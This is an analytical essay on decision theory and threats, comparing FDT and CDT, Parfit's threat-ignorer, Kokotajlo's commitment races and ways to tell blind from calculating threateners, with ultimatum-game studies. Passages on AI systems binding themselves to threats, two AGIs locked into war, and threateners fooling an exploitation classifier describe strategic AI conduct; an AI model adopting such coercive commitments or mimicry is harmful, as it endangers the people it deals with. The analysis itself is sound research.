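The blogger Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, defends refusing to pay against a still more extreme counterexample from another blogger, omnizoid. The blackmailer wants $1, and there is a one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) chance that he blackmails someone who would refuse. Heighn argues that the target makes its decision twice, first in the blackmailer's head and then in its own. If exposure would cost $1,000,000, refusing costs the target a tiny fraction of a cent on average, while paying costs about $1. The arithmetic is right, but the average includes cases in which no letter came, and Schwarz denies that those cases bear on what to do once a letter has arrived.

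A forum user called dxu, whose reply a reader relayed to Schwarz, argued that the target may be only a hypothetical version of itself, and very probably is if it refuses. This is easiest to accept if the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation, because the simulated target would also seem to see a letter, and its refusal would stop her from writing to the real one. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. His answer seems right if the blackmailer merely judges people's characters.

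The most effective reply is that FDT doesn't always favour refusing. In 2022 a reader, James, pointed out to Schwarz that a blackmailer may be fallible because she sometimes threatens people regardless of whether they would pay, and that an FDT agent will then pay if the demand is small enough. For a demand of $1 backed by $100,000 of harm, P/H is 0.00001, so the agent refuses only if the blackmailer would threaten fewer than one refuser in 100,000. Schwarz agreed that the answer depends on how she is fallible, but said that there could still be a highly reliable blackmailer against whom FDT forbids paying the dollar. He is right, so his objection stands, but it applies to far fewer blackmailers than his example suggests, because hardly any human judge of character is that accurate. Against an ordinary blackmailer asking for $1, FDT and CDT both recommend paying.

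The phrase "extremely reliable" can describe even a blind committer. Heighn points out that omnizoid's version could be about a man who blackmails everybody in a world where almost everybody pays, and says that FDT would then recommend paying. Suppose one blackmailer writes to all 10,000 people in a town with only ten refusers. Another, in a town with 5,000 payers and 5,000 refusers, writes to all the payers and, by mistake, to five refusers. In both towns 99.9% of the letters go to people who pay, but a refuser is certain to get a letter in the first town and has a one in 1,000 chance of getting one in the second. A target deciding whether to refuse needs to know how likely a refuser is to get a letter, and the blackmailer's success rate doesn't provide that.

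### Parfit's threat-ignorer

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) had already described someone who is right to become a refuser but wrong to refuse. Parfit uses "threat" for harm that would be worse for both parties (K is positive, in the terms used here) and "warning" for harm that would be worse only for the target. A *threat-fulfiller* always carries out his threats, even when this is worse for him. He is otherwise self-interested, so he makes a threat only if he expects to gain from it. He is therefore a responsive threatener who has bound himself to follow through. A *threat-ignorer* ignores threats even when she knows she will suffer for it. Parfit assumes that everyone is transparent, meaning that nobody can deceive anyone else. A threat-fulfiller then leaves threat-ignorers alone, because he would have to carry out any threat he made to them, which would make him worse off.

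In Parfit's story My Slavery, two people share a desert island. One has become a threat-fulfiller and has a bomb that could blow up the island, which he uses to make the other work for him. He has to leave his slave a life worth living, because otherwise the slave would have no reason to give in. Killing the master would not help the slave, since the bomb goes off unless the master regularly dials a secret number. But the slave can turn himself into a transparent threat-ignorer. His master might threaten him anyway, but the risk is small and the slave is almost certain to gain his freedom. Parfit concludes that the change is rational on the Self-interest Theory, under which each person should do what will be best for himself. If the slave can change only by coming to believe that ignoring threats is always rational, acquiring that belief is rational too.

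In Parfit's How I End My Slavery, the former master briefly forgets that his former slave now ignores threats. He wants a coconut that the former slave has just picked, and makes his usual threat to set off a bomb. The former slave refuses, knowing what will happen, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit says that the refusal was irrational, because it was disastrous for the man who refused and better for no one. The man was only "rationally irrational", since he acted on a belief that he had good reason to acquire. Parfit therefore rejects the principle that an act is rational if it is rational to make yourself believe that it is.

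FDT denies that the best policy can require an act that is irrational when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents always act as they would have precommitted to act. Parfit and Schwarz think that choosing what to bind yourself to and choosing what to do now are separate decisions, and that the good results of binding yourself to an act are no reason to carry it out.

The two views also differ on the master's lapse, in which a responsive threatener briefly acts like an unresponsive one. For Parfit, it doesn't matter how rare such lapses are, because this one has already happened. Under FDT, the rate matters. If the master would forget on one occasion in a thousand, the other man should hand over anything whose loss would be less than a thousandth as bad for him as the explosion, and refuse if the loss would be worse than that. He would therefore refuse to give up his freedom,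 but he might lose many coconuts.

### Where both sides need to know the type

Schwarz's engineer and Parfit's slave both choose a policy in advance, so they need the same information as an FDT target. In the running example (P = 10, H = 100, with two blind and eight responsive threats a year), always paying led to smaller losses, but only because as many as two threats in ten were blind. Parfit makes a similar point in an appendix, where he says that someone who is merely a threat-ignorer gains nothing if nobody else is a threat-fulfiller and gains most if everybody else is, and even then she only avoids losses.

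Schwarz thinks an engineer can get the benefits of refusing without FDT, by building a CDT agent with a vengeful streak. In his example, Stormy is considering blackmailing Donald. If Donald is so proud that he would rather ruin them both than give in, refusing is the right choice under CDT. Stormy can foresee this, so she doesn't blackmail him. Schwarz suggests that evolution could have favoured people like this, though he grants that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes with FDT.

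James complained that making the agent vengeful repairs a bad strategy by changing the agent's goals, which makes it impossible to judge the decision theory on its own. That should worry a theorist more than an engineer, whose difficulty is that vengefulness deters only threateners who foresee it. In the running example, the satisfaction of refusing would have to be worth more than 90 to make refusal worthwhile, and an agent with feelings that strong would also refuse every blind committer and suffer 100 of harm each time. The engineer could make the agent resent only calculating threateners, but the agent would then have to recognise them.

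A CDT agent that faces repeated threats is in a similar position. Schwarz's second clarification no longer applies, so refusing now may cause later threateners to expect a refusal. With the usual numbers, refusing for this reason isn't worthwhile. But if blind threats came only once every two years, the agent would lose 50 a year by refusing and 85 by paying. Refusing the first threat and suffering the harm would lose it 90 more than paying, which it would recover in a little over two and a half years if one refusal convinced all later threateners. The agent needs to know what types of threatener it will meet in future. The present threatener's type matters only if that threatener will return or others are likely to resemble it, whereas an FDT target in a one-off case needs to know the present threatener's type.

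### When the target cannot tell whether anyone predicted it

Let q be the chance that the threatener is responsive and forecasts the target accurately, and 1 − q the chance that it is blind. As in the earlier comparison of policies, refusing is better when the chance of a blind threat is below P/H, so an FDT target refuses when

q > 1 − P/H.

So in the running example, the target must be more than 90% sure that a prediction took place. If the demand is $1 and the threatened harm is $100,000, the target must be more than 99.999% sure.

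Doubt about whether the threatener predicts and doubt about how well it predicts can together make a target pay when neither would alone. If a responsive threatener mistakenly threatens a refuser with probability e, the condition for refusing becomes q(1 − e) > 1 − P/H. In the running example, an FDT target refuses if q = 0.95 and e = 0, and also if q = 1 and e = 0.08. With q = 0.95 and e = 0.08, the left side falls to 0.874 and the target pays.

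Here q has to be the probability before the letter arrives. Suppose q = 0.95 and e = 0.01. A policy of refusing loses 5.95 on average and a policy of paying loses 10, so the FDT target refuses. If the target is certain that it will refuse and the letter comes anyway, it should think there is an 84% chance that the sender is blind. If it used this figure in the formula instead of the original 5%, it would pay. But both kinds of threatener write to payers, so the letter would no longer be evidence about which kind sent it. The chance of a blind sender would return to 5%, the target would refuse again, and the cycle would repeat.

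The agent that Yudkowsky and Soares describe avoids this loop. When it receives the letter, it asks what its procedure should do on receiving one, and it still considers the histories in which no letter came. This makes the advice stable. But the target then refuses while believing that the threatener probably didn't base the threat on a forecast of the target's response, and that if it did, the forecast has already failed. Schwarz's objection is most persuasive here because, in either case, refusing brings on the harm if the threatener follows through.

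A threatener's prediction can be accurate without depending on how the target makes decisions. The philosopher William MacAskill imagines an agent who looks at a physical trait that disposes people towards a certain choice, and rewards them accordingly. He assumes that under FDT this agent would count as a predictor. Heighn replies in the same post that the agent would not, because a forecast based on the trait doesn't depend on the person's decision procedure. Similarly, a blackmailer might choose her targets because people with their income usually pay. An FDT target should treat her as blind, however often she is right, because a decision to refuse would not have changed the target's income.

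It is harder to say what the target should do if the blackmailer relied on a forecast about people in general. Under FDT, the target considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output everywhere it runs, so if most potential victims share that procedure, their joint refusal might have kept her from making threats at all. Schwarz regards this breadth as a fault. In his example, a man would be miserable with children, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends that he have them. Heighn calls the comparison unfair because it fixes the father's theory as FDT, whatever theory the son follows. When FDT is applied to threats, whether the same blackmailer counts as responsive or blind could depend on how many others reason as the target does.

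An FDT target can adopt a policy of refusing by default but paying when something about the threat, such as a published oath or a program that makes no forecast, shows that the sender would have made it regardless of the expected response. A responsive threatener who knows of this policy has a reason to swear the oath or write the program.

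## Can a calculating threatener make itself blind?

A target that refuses calculating threateners but gives in to blind ones gives the calculating ones a reason to blind themselves. Parfit's island story suggests this. The slave can free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer only because his master "foolishly" never threatened to ignore such a change. A cleverer master would have bound himself to keep making threats and carrying them out whatever the slave became, so the slave would have gained nothing by changing. This master would be a blind committer, since he would consult no forecast when he made a threat, but he would have blinded himself because he forecast that doing so would keep the slave at work.

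A threatener gains from blinding itself only if some of the targets it will meet pay blind threateners but refuse responsive ones. Suppose that in the running example (P = 10, H = 100, K = 2) some targets pay everyone, some refuse everyone, and some pay only blind threateners. A responsive threatener collects from the targets who pay everyone and leaves the others alone. If it blinds itself, it also collects 10 from each target who pays only blind threateners, but it loses 2 on each target who refuses everyone, because it now threatens them too. Blinding itself is therefore profitable if there is more than one target who pays only blind threateners for every five who refuse everyone (K/P = 1/5).

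### Binding oneself, and racing to do it first

Discussions of how people can gain by giving up options usually start with the economist Thomas Schelling. Harrenstein and colleagues quote his view that strategy is about exploiting potential force, not applying it efficiently, and illustrate the idea with a small game. Row picks top or bottom, and Column picks left or right. If Column plays left, Row gets 1 from top and 0 from bottom. If Column plays right, Row gets 3 from top and 2 from bottom. Top is better for Row whatever Column does, so Column expects it and plays left, which gives Column 3 and Row 1. But if Row convinces Column that it has bound itself to play bottom, its worse option, Column does better by playing right, and Row gets 2 instead of 1.

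Column, for its part, would like to bind itself to play left. If both players bind themselves and neither convinces the other that it has done so, both get 0. Harrenstein and colleagues rule out such collisions between commitments by assuming that the players commit in a fixed order, but they leave open what decides the order.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) considers what happens when players compete to go first. It is concerned with what Kokotajlo calls consequentialists, agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how the present situation came about. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They are also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough reputation at stake. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can therefore largely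 control the other. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

"First" here depends on what an agent has learned when it commits, not on clock time. Each agent learns about the others at its own pace and yields to any commitments it knows about when it chooses. An agent that commits before thinking about the other side has nothing to yield to, so the race rewards committing in ignorance. A racer becomes a blind committer by deliberately not working out what its target would do.

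Kokotajlo compares the result to a collective action problem. All the agents would do better if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest. He imagines two artificial general intelligences that each resolve, early on, to punish bullies heavily, meaning only to protect themselves. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are mathematical rules for dividing a gain fairly, but they can give different answers. When the two systems meet years later, they are locked into all-out war.

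People have trouble binding themselves like this. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to tell her parents she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. He asks how badly this would have gone if she had been able to commit to it. He thinks an AI system could commit itself much more easily, by altering its own code. Harrenstein and colleagues point out that if nobody can reprogram a software agent while it is running, the agent is in effect committed to its specification.

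One reader replied to Kokotajlo that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it, so if both drivers in Chicken wear blindfolds, neither has any reason to throw out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo answered that a blindfold works in only one direction, since the other driver can still see the person wearing it, and that putting it on is a kind of commitment to act on one's prior beliefs. A target of threats that blindfolds itself also has to treat all threateners alike, because it won't look at which kind it faces. In the running example, it then loses at least 100 a year, compared with 56 if it uses the better of the two classifiers.

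*Boomerang* proposes a protocol to slow the race down. Commitments do not bind until a mandatory delay has passed. Each participant then confirms or reverts its commitment, and can make that choice depend on what the others choose. This would help a target, because a threatener that confirmed its threat only after seeing the target's decision could not appear blind. But the threatener has to join the protocol, and one that hopes to gain from looking blind has little reason to.

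### Refusing the decision to become a rock

Forum writers use *rock* to mean an agent that has a fixed ultimatum and cannot negotiate. Punishing a rock for its demand seems pointless, since it cannot learn or change its mind. If everyone accepts this reasoning, any agent that can turn itself into a rock will get what it demands.

The 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues against this conclusion. It says that real rocks are either stupid, and so have no power in this sort of bargaining, or the work of more intelligent beings, in which case the real negotiation is with their makers. It also says that agents don't have to commit in a hurry, because an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it settles its own commitment before looking at anyone else's.

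A commenter on the post developed the point about makers into an argument about where rocks come from. A target that refuses a rock's ultimatum is opposing the earlier decision to become a rock, rather than the rock itself, even though nothing else is left of the decision-maker. Strategists might respond by hiding where their rocks came from. But if most of the rocks that targets meet are disguised strategists, targets will come to suspect all rocks and refuse them, so the disguise works only while it is rare enough for targets to overlook.

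The argument has the right structure, but "most" is too weak. If all eight responsive threateners in the running example turned themselves into perfect rocks, the target would see ten identical rocks a year and would still do better to pay them all, as it did when it could not tell threateners apart. Refusing becomes better than paying only when there are more than 18 disguised rocks for every two genuine ones, so over 90% must be disguised.

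For refusal to benefit the target, the people deciding whether to become rocks must also foresee it, or hear of it in time to change their plans. A rock that already exists will carry out its threat, so the target loses 100 by refusing it, whatever the rock's origin.

The author then found a case that the argument from origins doesn't cover. Suppose a target generally refuses rocks but yields to any agent that became a rock before realising that the target would make this exception. The exception saves the target from harm whenever it meets such a rock. It doesn't increase the number of such rocks, because by definition they didn't become rocks to benefit from it. So becoming a rock may be a winning strategy, as long as the agent doesn't know that it is. Three days after giving the original solution a 75% chance of working, the author called this case a potentially fatal flaw.

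The commenter's position might hold if refusal can influence even agents that can't foresee it in detail. The author suggested that this might happen because a complex mind may make its decisions using simple algorithms, some of which a simpler mind can imagine. A crude agent could not simulate the target, but it might still grasp that things like the target tend to punish unfair demands. This is plausible only if the crude agent thinks about targets at all.

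Kokotajlo's racers fall awkwardly in between. A racer avoids thinking about its particular target, but it hurries to commit because it expects others to be cowards. If that expectation comes from evidence about how targets behave, a general practice of refusing rocks would change it, and the racer would lose its reason to commit. If the racer would have guessed the same thing in any world, the targets' practice has no effect on it, and from the target's side it is just as blind as a machine that someone wired up at random.

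### Is it stupid to carry out a threat at a loss?

When a threatener does harm that gains it nothing, a target may conclude that it is irrational. Yudkowsky came close to this in the comments under Kokotajlo's post. He wrote that commitment races occur only among agents who in some sense act like idiots when they meet an apparently committed opponent. (His own response would be to concede just seldom enough that the opponent gains nothing by asking for too much.)

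Kokotajlo argued that someone exploits you only if they benefit, so nobody can exploit a rock, and nobody can use threats to exploit an agent that never gives in. But others may still do terrible things to such an agent, even though they gain nothing by it. A commenter agreed and added that a threatener who does harm at a loss isn't necessarily stupid. It may be following through on a commitment it made earlier because it expected to gain on average, even though this case turned out badly.

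The running example supports the commenter. A bound threatener loses 2 each time it carries out a threat, which will look foolish to anyone who sees only that moment. But binding itself was profitable if more than one target in six was going to pay. If four in five pay, a perfectly calculating threatener will still carry out its threat at a loss in one case out of five. Such an act is evidence that the threatener had bound itself or doesn't care about its own losses, but it is little evidence of whether the threatener calculated before binding itself.

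Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, explains why capable agents might make such commitments. Training or competition may well favour agents who impress those who can observe them. He doubts that it also favours committing to a fair demand when a more aggressive one looks better in advance and the other side will not see the commitment before making its own. The commenter in the earlier exchange thought aggressive commitments would be rare overall, because an agent would probably need to have very little to lose. Neither had data, and the answer probably depends on what the agents want.

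### Kokotajlo's exploitation classifier

In the same discussion, Kokotajlo suggested a defence that doesn't require a new decision theory. An ordinary agent that maximises expected utility would be given a classifier for the question "would this constitute me being exploited?" The agent would apply the classifier to each situation it imagines while deciding what to do, and avoid any action that triggers it strongly enough. Alternatively, the agent could assign a huge negative utility to being exploited. Kokotajlo suspects that the two designs may be equivalent but isn't sure.

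This classification is harder than the one in the earlier calculations because, to handle rocks, the classifier must recognise that giving in to an agent that cannot calculate may still reward one that did calculate.

It is vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a classifier go wrong. A threatener could search for a form of exploitation that the classifier doesn't recognise, such as a rock with a convincingly innocent past. Kokotajlo thinks the problem may not be hard. An opponent that is far more intelligent than the target, or can simulate it in detail, will probably win anyway, so a defence that fails only against such opponents loses little. He also suggests that the classifier could treat the search itself as exploitation. If the target learns that someone simulated it to find a loophole, it refuses whatever the search produced. The target would then be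 vulnerable only to simulations it didn't know about.

That last condition matters a great deal for threats, because a strategist that wants to pass for a blind committer has to hide that it studied the target. The classifier fails whenever this mimicry succeeds, so Kokotajlo's patch only helps against careless mimics.

A commenter objected that the constraint protects an agent only if its opponents respond sensibly to it. Opponents could use the same reasoning to adopt their own rigid constraints against accepting less than they demand. Kokotajlo replied that, by his definition, the constraint works against any opponent, because the opponent doesn't profit. But he said a consequentialist would adopt it only if it expected to meet few enough agents who would harm it anyway. This is again the comparison between the share of blind threats and P/H.

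Another reader thought conditional commitments would solve the problem, because an agent could commit to refuse unless it later learned of a good reason not to. Kokotajlo answered that any target working out which exceptions to allow may realise that a certain kind of agent will threaten it whatever it commits to. If the target is a coward, it will then add an exception for that kind of agent, and other agents will want to look like that kind.

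### The price of mimicry

How far a target can trust a sign of blindness depends on what it costs a responsive threatener to produce it. With the better classifier in the running example (s = 0.8 and f = 0.1), an undisguised responsive threatener stays away. Now suppose that it can acquire whatever signs the classifier looks for, perhaps by publishing an oath or handing the threat over to a program, and that the target then believes it as often as the real thing. It is paid 80% of the time and has to carry out its threat the other 20%, so each threat earns it

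0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6.

Without the disguise, a calculating threatener would make no threat and earn nothing, so it will spend up to 7.6 on the disguise. In general, the limit is sP − (1 − s)K. A sign of blindness deters such threateners only if faking it costs more than this limit.

If the disguise costs less, all eight responsive threateners adopt it and the target's yearly loss rises from 56 to 280. That is more than the target would lose by paying everyone (100) or refusing everyone (200). Each mimic adds an average of 28 a year to the target's loss, so using the classifier is still better than paying everyone if there is one mimic (84), but worse if there are two (112).

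A disguise is worth more to a mimic when the target is more willing to believe the sign of blindness. At s = 0.9, it is worth 8.8, and if the target always believed the sign, it would be worth the full 10. A disguise is also worth more when the demand is larger. For a threatener asking for 5 instead of 10, it would be worth at most 3.6, so a target can reasonably accept evidence of blindness that is easier to fake when the demand is small. The harm, H, doesn't appear in the formula. A target that faces a terrible harm has more reason to fear a false refusal, but a mimic gains no more from it than from any other target that concedes the same amount.

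A large K protects the target if the mimic really binds itself. In the Mechanical Blackmail, with s = 0.8, the blackmailer would expect to gain $800 and lose $200,000, so she wouldn't adopt the disguise even if it were free. A bluffer who only pretends to be bound and backs down when refused doesn't risk K. In the running example, the bluffer would pay up to 8 for the disguise, compared with 7.6 for a mimic that binds itself, although refusing the bluffer does the target no harm.

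All these prices are per threat, but a threatener can often reuse a disguise. If rewriting its own code costs it 50, the rewrite is too expensive for a single threat but becomes profitable with the seventh. A sign that the threatener must produce afresh for each target is therefore better evidence than one it can produce once and reuse.

Real blindness has lasting disadvantages that a disguise doesn't. One reader of Kokotajlo's post pointed out that a commitment gives up future options, so an agent that can bind itself completely should be much more reluctant to do so than a person who can break an oath. A truly blind threatener also can't skip the blanket refusers, and loses 2 on each of them. If blindness gains a threatener 7.6 from each target that tries to pay only the blind, it does better to stay responsive when it meets more than 3.8 blanket refusers for every such target. People who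 refuse everyone therefore protect targets who make exceptions for the blind, because they reduce what a threatener gains by becoming blind.

### What the target has to find out

To decide whether refusing could have prevented a threat, the target has to know both whether the threatener is bound now and how it became bound.

| How the threatener came to be bound | Could a known practice of refusing such threateners have prevented it? |
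|---|---|
| It saw that targets pay bound threateners, and bound itself | Yes |
| It bound itself on a guess about targets that it never checked | No, if it would have guessed the same anyway |
| A designer who expected targets to pay built it that way | Yes, if the designer knew of the practice |
| People copied it because earlier versions had made money | Not the first versions, but probably the later copies |
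| It took a vow for reasons that had nothing to do with payment | No |

The designer's case matters because a strategist can deliberately build an agent that has never considered whether targets pay, and then truthfully point to the agent's ignorance. The target should trace the threat back to the last person or system that could have taken the target's likely response into account.

When threats spread by copying, there may be nobody who predicted how targets would respond. Suppose several people write blackmail scripts for no good reason, some of the scripts happen to make money, and others copy those without asking why they work. The number of scripts in circulation then depends on how many targets pay. Each script is like the thermostat, which doesn't adapt to rewiring, although the process that produced it would have. Refusing can still reduce the number of threats, but only after refusals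 have made the scripts unprofitable, and the targets who refuse early suffer most of the harm.

A target that follows FDT can keep the rule from the previous section, with the same threshold for refusing, but it must define q more broadly. Now q is the chance that either the threat or the decision to become bound was based on an accurate forecast of the target.

A threatener's past oath proves at most that it is bound now. The target also needs to know what the threatener believed about targets when it swore the oath, and whether that belief would have been different if targets like this one usually refused.

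## What can be read from a threatener's behaviour?

A target can seldom find out what a threatener believed when it committed to the threat. Asking doesn't help, because a calculating threatener would claim that it never considered how the target would respond. But the target can often see some of what the threatener does, and calculating threateners would usually behave differently from others.

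| Sign | Responsive threatener | Blind committer | Malfunctioning system | Irrational agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it selects | Likely payers | Anyone its rule covers, including refusers | Anyone the fault reaches | People it resents, or anyone at hand |
| Whether it studies the target first | Yes, especially the target's willingness to pay | Only as far as it needs to deliver the threat | No | Perhaps closely, to find out what hurts |
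| Whether the demand fits what the target can pay | Usually | Only if its rule contains a formula for this | Only by accident | Often not |
| How it reacts to delay or a counter-offer | It haggles, unless it has bound itself | It keeps to its terms | Not at all, or in a way unrelated to the message | Unpredictably |
| What it does when nobody can respond | It makes no threat, unless others are watching | It threatens anyway | It carries on | It carries on if it wants the harm |

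Signs that a threatener is calculating how its target will respond are generally more trustworthy than signs that it isn't, because a threatener that would commit regardless has no reason to pretend to calculate, whereas one that calculates may have reason to hide it. A target can therefore usually believe signs of calculation, but if it sees none, it has to ask how hard they would be to hide.

### Whom the threatener selects

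Suppose that a threatener can reach 100 firms, 40 of which have a known policy of never paying, and it threatens ten. If it ignored the policy when choosing, there would be about a 0.4% chance that none of the ten were refusers. Finding no refusers among the ten is therefore strong evidence that something steers the threats away from them.

Firms that refuse to pay may be attacked less often even if the attacker doesn't predict how they will respond. They may also keep their software up to date, in which case an automated attack that works only on old software would miss them. A fairer comparison is between payers and refusers with the same software.

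The same problem arises with kidnapping, where people often ask whether kidnappers prefer hostages whose governments pay. Suppose newspapers report 30 kidnappings of citizens of a country that pays ransoms and 10 of citizens of a country that doesn't. If 3,000 of the first country's citizens live in the region and 1,000 of the second's, both groups face the same 1% risk, and the difference in reported kidnappings is not evidence of selection. But if the paying government also settles half of its cases in secret, 60 of its citizens were kidnapped, and their risk is 2%. Kidnappers may also seize any foreigner they can and learn the nationality later, in which case a government's policy affects what happens to hostages but not who becomes one. And a family or an employer may pay when the government won't, so the kidnappers may be predicting their response rather than the government's.

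A threatener that picks targets it expects to pay can disguise this by threatening some refusers too. In the running example (P = 10, H = 100, K = 2), a threatener with six payers and four refusers among its targets gains 60 from the payers and loses only 8 on the refusers. The same disguise would ruin the blackmailer in the Mechanical Blackmail, who loses $1,000,000 on every refuser. A bluffer loses nothing by threatening refusers and then backing down, so the target should count threats against refusers as evidence against selection only if the threatener carried them out.

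### Whether it studies the target

A responsive threatener needs to know how the target will respond, so it has a reason to look up the target's past conduct, its insurance and who makes its decisions. A blind committer may also do research, since it has to find the target and be able to harm it, so what matters is which facts the threatener looks for. A firm's network diagram helps a threatener harm the firm, while the firm's statements about ransom payments help only in predicting its response. An irrational agent with a grudge may know the target better than anyone, but it will have looked for what the target values most, not for signs that the target gives in to threats.

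Research on a target is easy to hide. It may also have happened long before the threat, or somebody else may have done it, so its apparent absence proves very little. For example, a criminal who buys a list of people likely to pay benefits from somebody else's forecast.

### Whether the demand fits

A demand that closely matches what a target can afford suggests that someone calculated it from the target's finances, but it doesn't show that they considered whether the target would refuse. For example, a script could demand 1% of turnover from every company in a register, including those that never pay.

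Making the same demand of everyone is better evidence of blindness, because it is expensive to fake when targets differ in how much they can pay. Suppose ten targets can pay 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. A threatener that fits each demand to its target collects 55. One that asks everyone for the same amount can collect at most 30, by asking for 5 or 6. A threatener that could tailor its demands would therefore give up at least 25 by pretending to ignore its targets' means. If the targets are all about equally rich, the pretence costs it almost nothing.

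An impossible demand suggests that something has gone wrong or that the threatener wants the harm to happen. If the deadline passed before the letter arrived, or the payment account doesn't exist, the threatener can't be collecting much from anyone.

### How it reacts to delay and counter-offers

The target can test this by asking for another week or offering half of what was demanded. A threatener that lowers its demand after learning that the target is short of money is adjusting to the target's likely response. A malfunctioning system may also reply, but its reply won't depend on the content of the message. The target can check this by sending two quite different messages.

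Silence after a counter-offer is weaker evidence than haggling. A mimic that stays silent loses only the partial payment it might have had, and a responsive threatener that has bound itself can't haggle even if it wants to. Haggling is also ambiguous, because a threatener might adjust its price to each target yet decide to threaten without first considering whether the target would refuse outright.

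### What it does when nobody can respond

Suppose an extortion script sends a demand to a company that closed two years ago. Nobody can pay, so a responsive threatener would have no reason to make the threat. Whether a threatener sends demands to targets that can't pay separates responsive threateners from the rest better than the other signs do, but only under two conditions. The threatener must have had the chance to learn that the company had closed, a condition that comes from the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, and the threat must have begun after the closure.

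To fake this sign, a mimic has to do harm at a cost of K with no prospect of P. In the running example K is only 2, and the mimic can show the harm to many later targets, so it can bear that cost. But faking the sign only helps the mimic if later targets learn of the harm, so a target can look for cases that the threatener had no reason to think anybody would discover, such as entries in the records of a bankrupt firm.

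### An update with numbers

A target in the running example has always paid, so two in ten of the threats it receives are blind. When a new threat arrives, the target looks for three signs. The probabilities here are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Sign | Probability if blind | Probability if responsive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threatener has carried out a threat against a known refuser | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
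| It makes the same demand of everyone | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| It ignores a counter-offer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The target should use Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds that the threatener is blind by the likelihood ratio for each sign it finds. The odds start at 2 to 8, or 0.25. The first sign raises them to 1.5 (a probability of 60%), the second to 3 (75%) and the third to 4.5 (82%).

Suppose the target knows nothing about the first two signs, and the threatener responds to the target's counter-offer by lowering the demand. The likelihood ratio for this response is 0.1/0.4, so the odds that the threat is blind fall from 0.25 to 0.0625, and the probability falls from 20% to about 6%. If responsive threateners back down when refused, the target should pay only when that probability is above P/H, which is 10%, so the lower demand changes its decision from paying to refusing. If the threatener had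 not replied, the probability would have risen to 27%, and the target would still have paid.

The ratios can be multiplied only if the signs are independent within each type. Mimicry makes them dependent, because a threatener that fakes one sign will probably fake the others. Suppose that one responsive threatener in five is a mimic that shows each sign as often as a blind committer does. Blind committers and mimics show all three signs with probability 0.432, and other responsive threateners do so with probability 0.024. The average probability across all responsive threateners is then about 0.106, which lowers the combined ratio from 18 to about 4. A target that finds all three signs should be only 51% sure that the threat is blind.

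Demanding a lot of evidence can also be a mistake. If responsive threateners have bound themselves and there are no mimics, a target that pays only when it finds all three signs makes very few false concessions (2.4%). But it refuses more than half of the blind committers and loses 122 a year, more than the 100 it would lose by paying everyone. If it paid whenever it found the first sign and ignored the other two, it would lose 92.

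### Do people distinguish chance from intention?

Human targets seem to make this kind of distinction without being taught to. Much of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A low offer is a little like a threat, since the second player must take the small share or lose it.

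*When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995) compared responses to offers made by people with responses to offers generated at random by a computer. Responders accepted unequal offers more often when they came from the computer. Rejecting an offer costs the responder money, and a habit of rejecting unequal offers is profitable only if proposers foresee it and offer more. Random offers don't depend on what the responder is expected to do, so the responders behaved as if they were distinguishing proposers who would adjust to expected rejections from one that would not.

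But they may have had a different reason. A random draw gives everyone the same chance of the larger share, so people might accept its results because they think the procedure is fair. Later experimenters found that responders accept the unequal result of a fair lottery about as readily as an equal split, which fits this explanation. A device rigged in the proposer's favour would be a better test, because it would be unfair but its results still wouldn't be based on a prediction of whether the responder would refuse.

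People don't completely excuse a blind source either. In *When Fairness Matters*, Harvey, Nickerson and Wozniak (2023) told participants truthfully whether a person had chosen an offer or a lottery had assigned it, and in both cases participants rejected unequal offers more often than equal ones. Still, if the tendency Blount found carries over from small sums of money to threats, a threatener could benefit just by letting a machine deliver its demand.

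### Anger, real and faked

An angry threatener looks less calculating than a calm one. In *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, Reed and DeScioli (2017) describe a theory that explains emotions like anger by their strategic use in making threats and promises credible. On this view, anger makes a threat more credible because an angry person will do harm that a calm person would decide was not worth it.

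In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, Reed, DeScioli and Pinker (2014) tested the idea with an ultimatum game in which the responder made the threat. Proposers decided how much to offer while they watched a film clip of an angry or neutral face and read a demand. Some read a demand for half the money, which is easy to believe because many people would reject less. Others read a demand for 70%, which is harder to believe because anyone offered half would lose a lot by rejecting it. The angry face raised offers only when the demand was for 70%.

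In *Predictably Angry*, Van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2018) tested whether a face actually predicts what its owner will do. Observers saw photos and videos of responders in an ultimatum game and tried to pick out those who had rejected a low offer. They did 10% better than random guessing, or about 55% correct if guessing is right half the time. A target that thought a threatener had an even chance of following through should therefore raise its estimate to about 55% after seeing an angry face. In the running example, the target pays whenever the chance is above 10%, so the face should make no difference to its decision.

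Faking anger can backfire. *The Consequences of Faking Anger in Negotiations* (Côté, Hideg and van Kleef, 2013) examines surface acting, which means displaying an emotion without feeling it. In a face-to-face negotiation, people demanded more when their counterpart faked anger, apparently because they trusted that counterpart less. Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool* describes another of the experiments, in which participants selling a car watched a video of a possible buyer. They asked the lowest price after seeing real anger, a higher one after seeing no emotion, and the highest after seeing faked anger.

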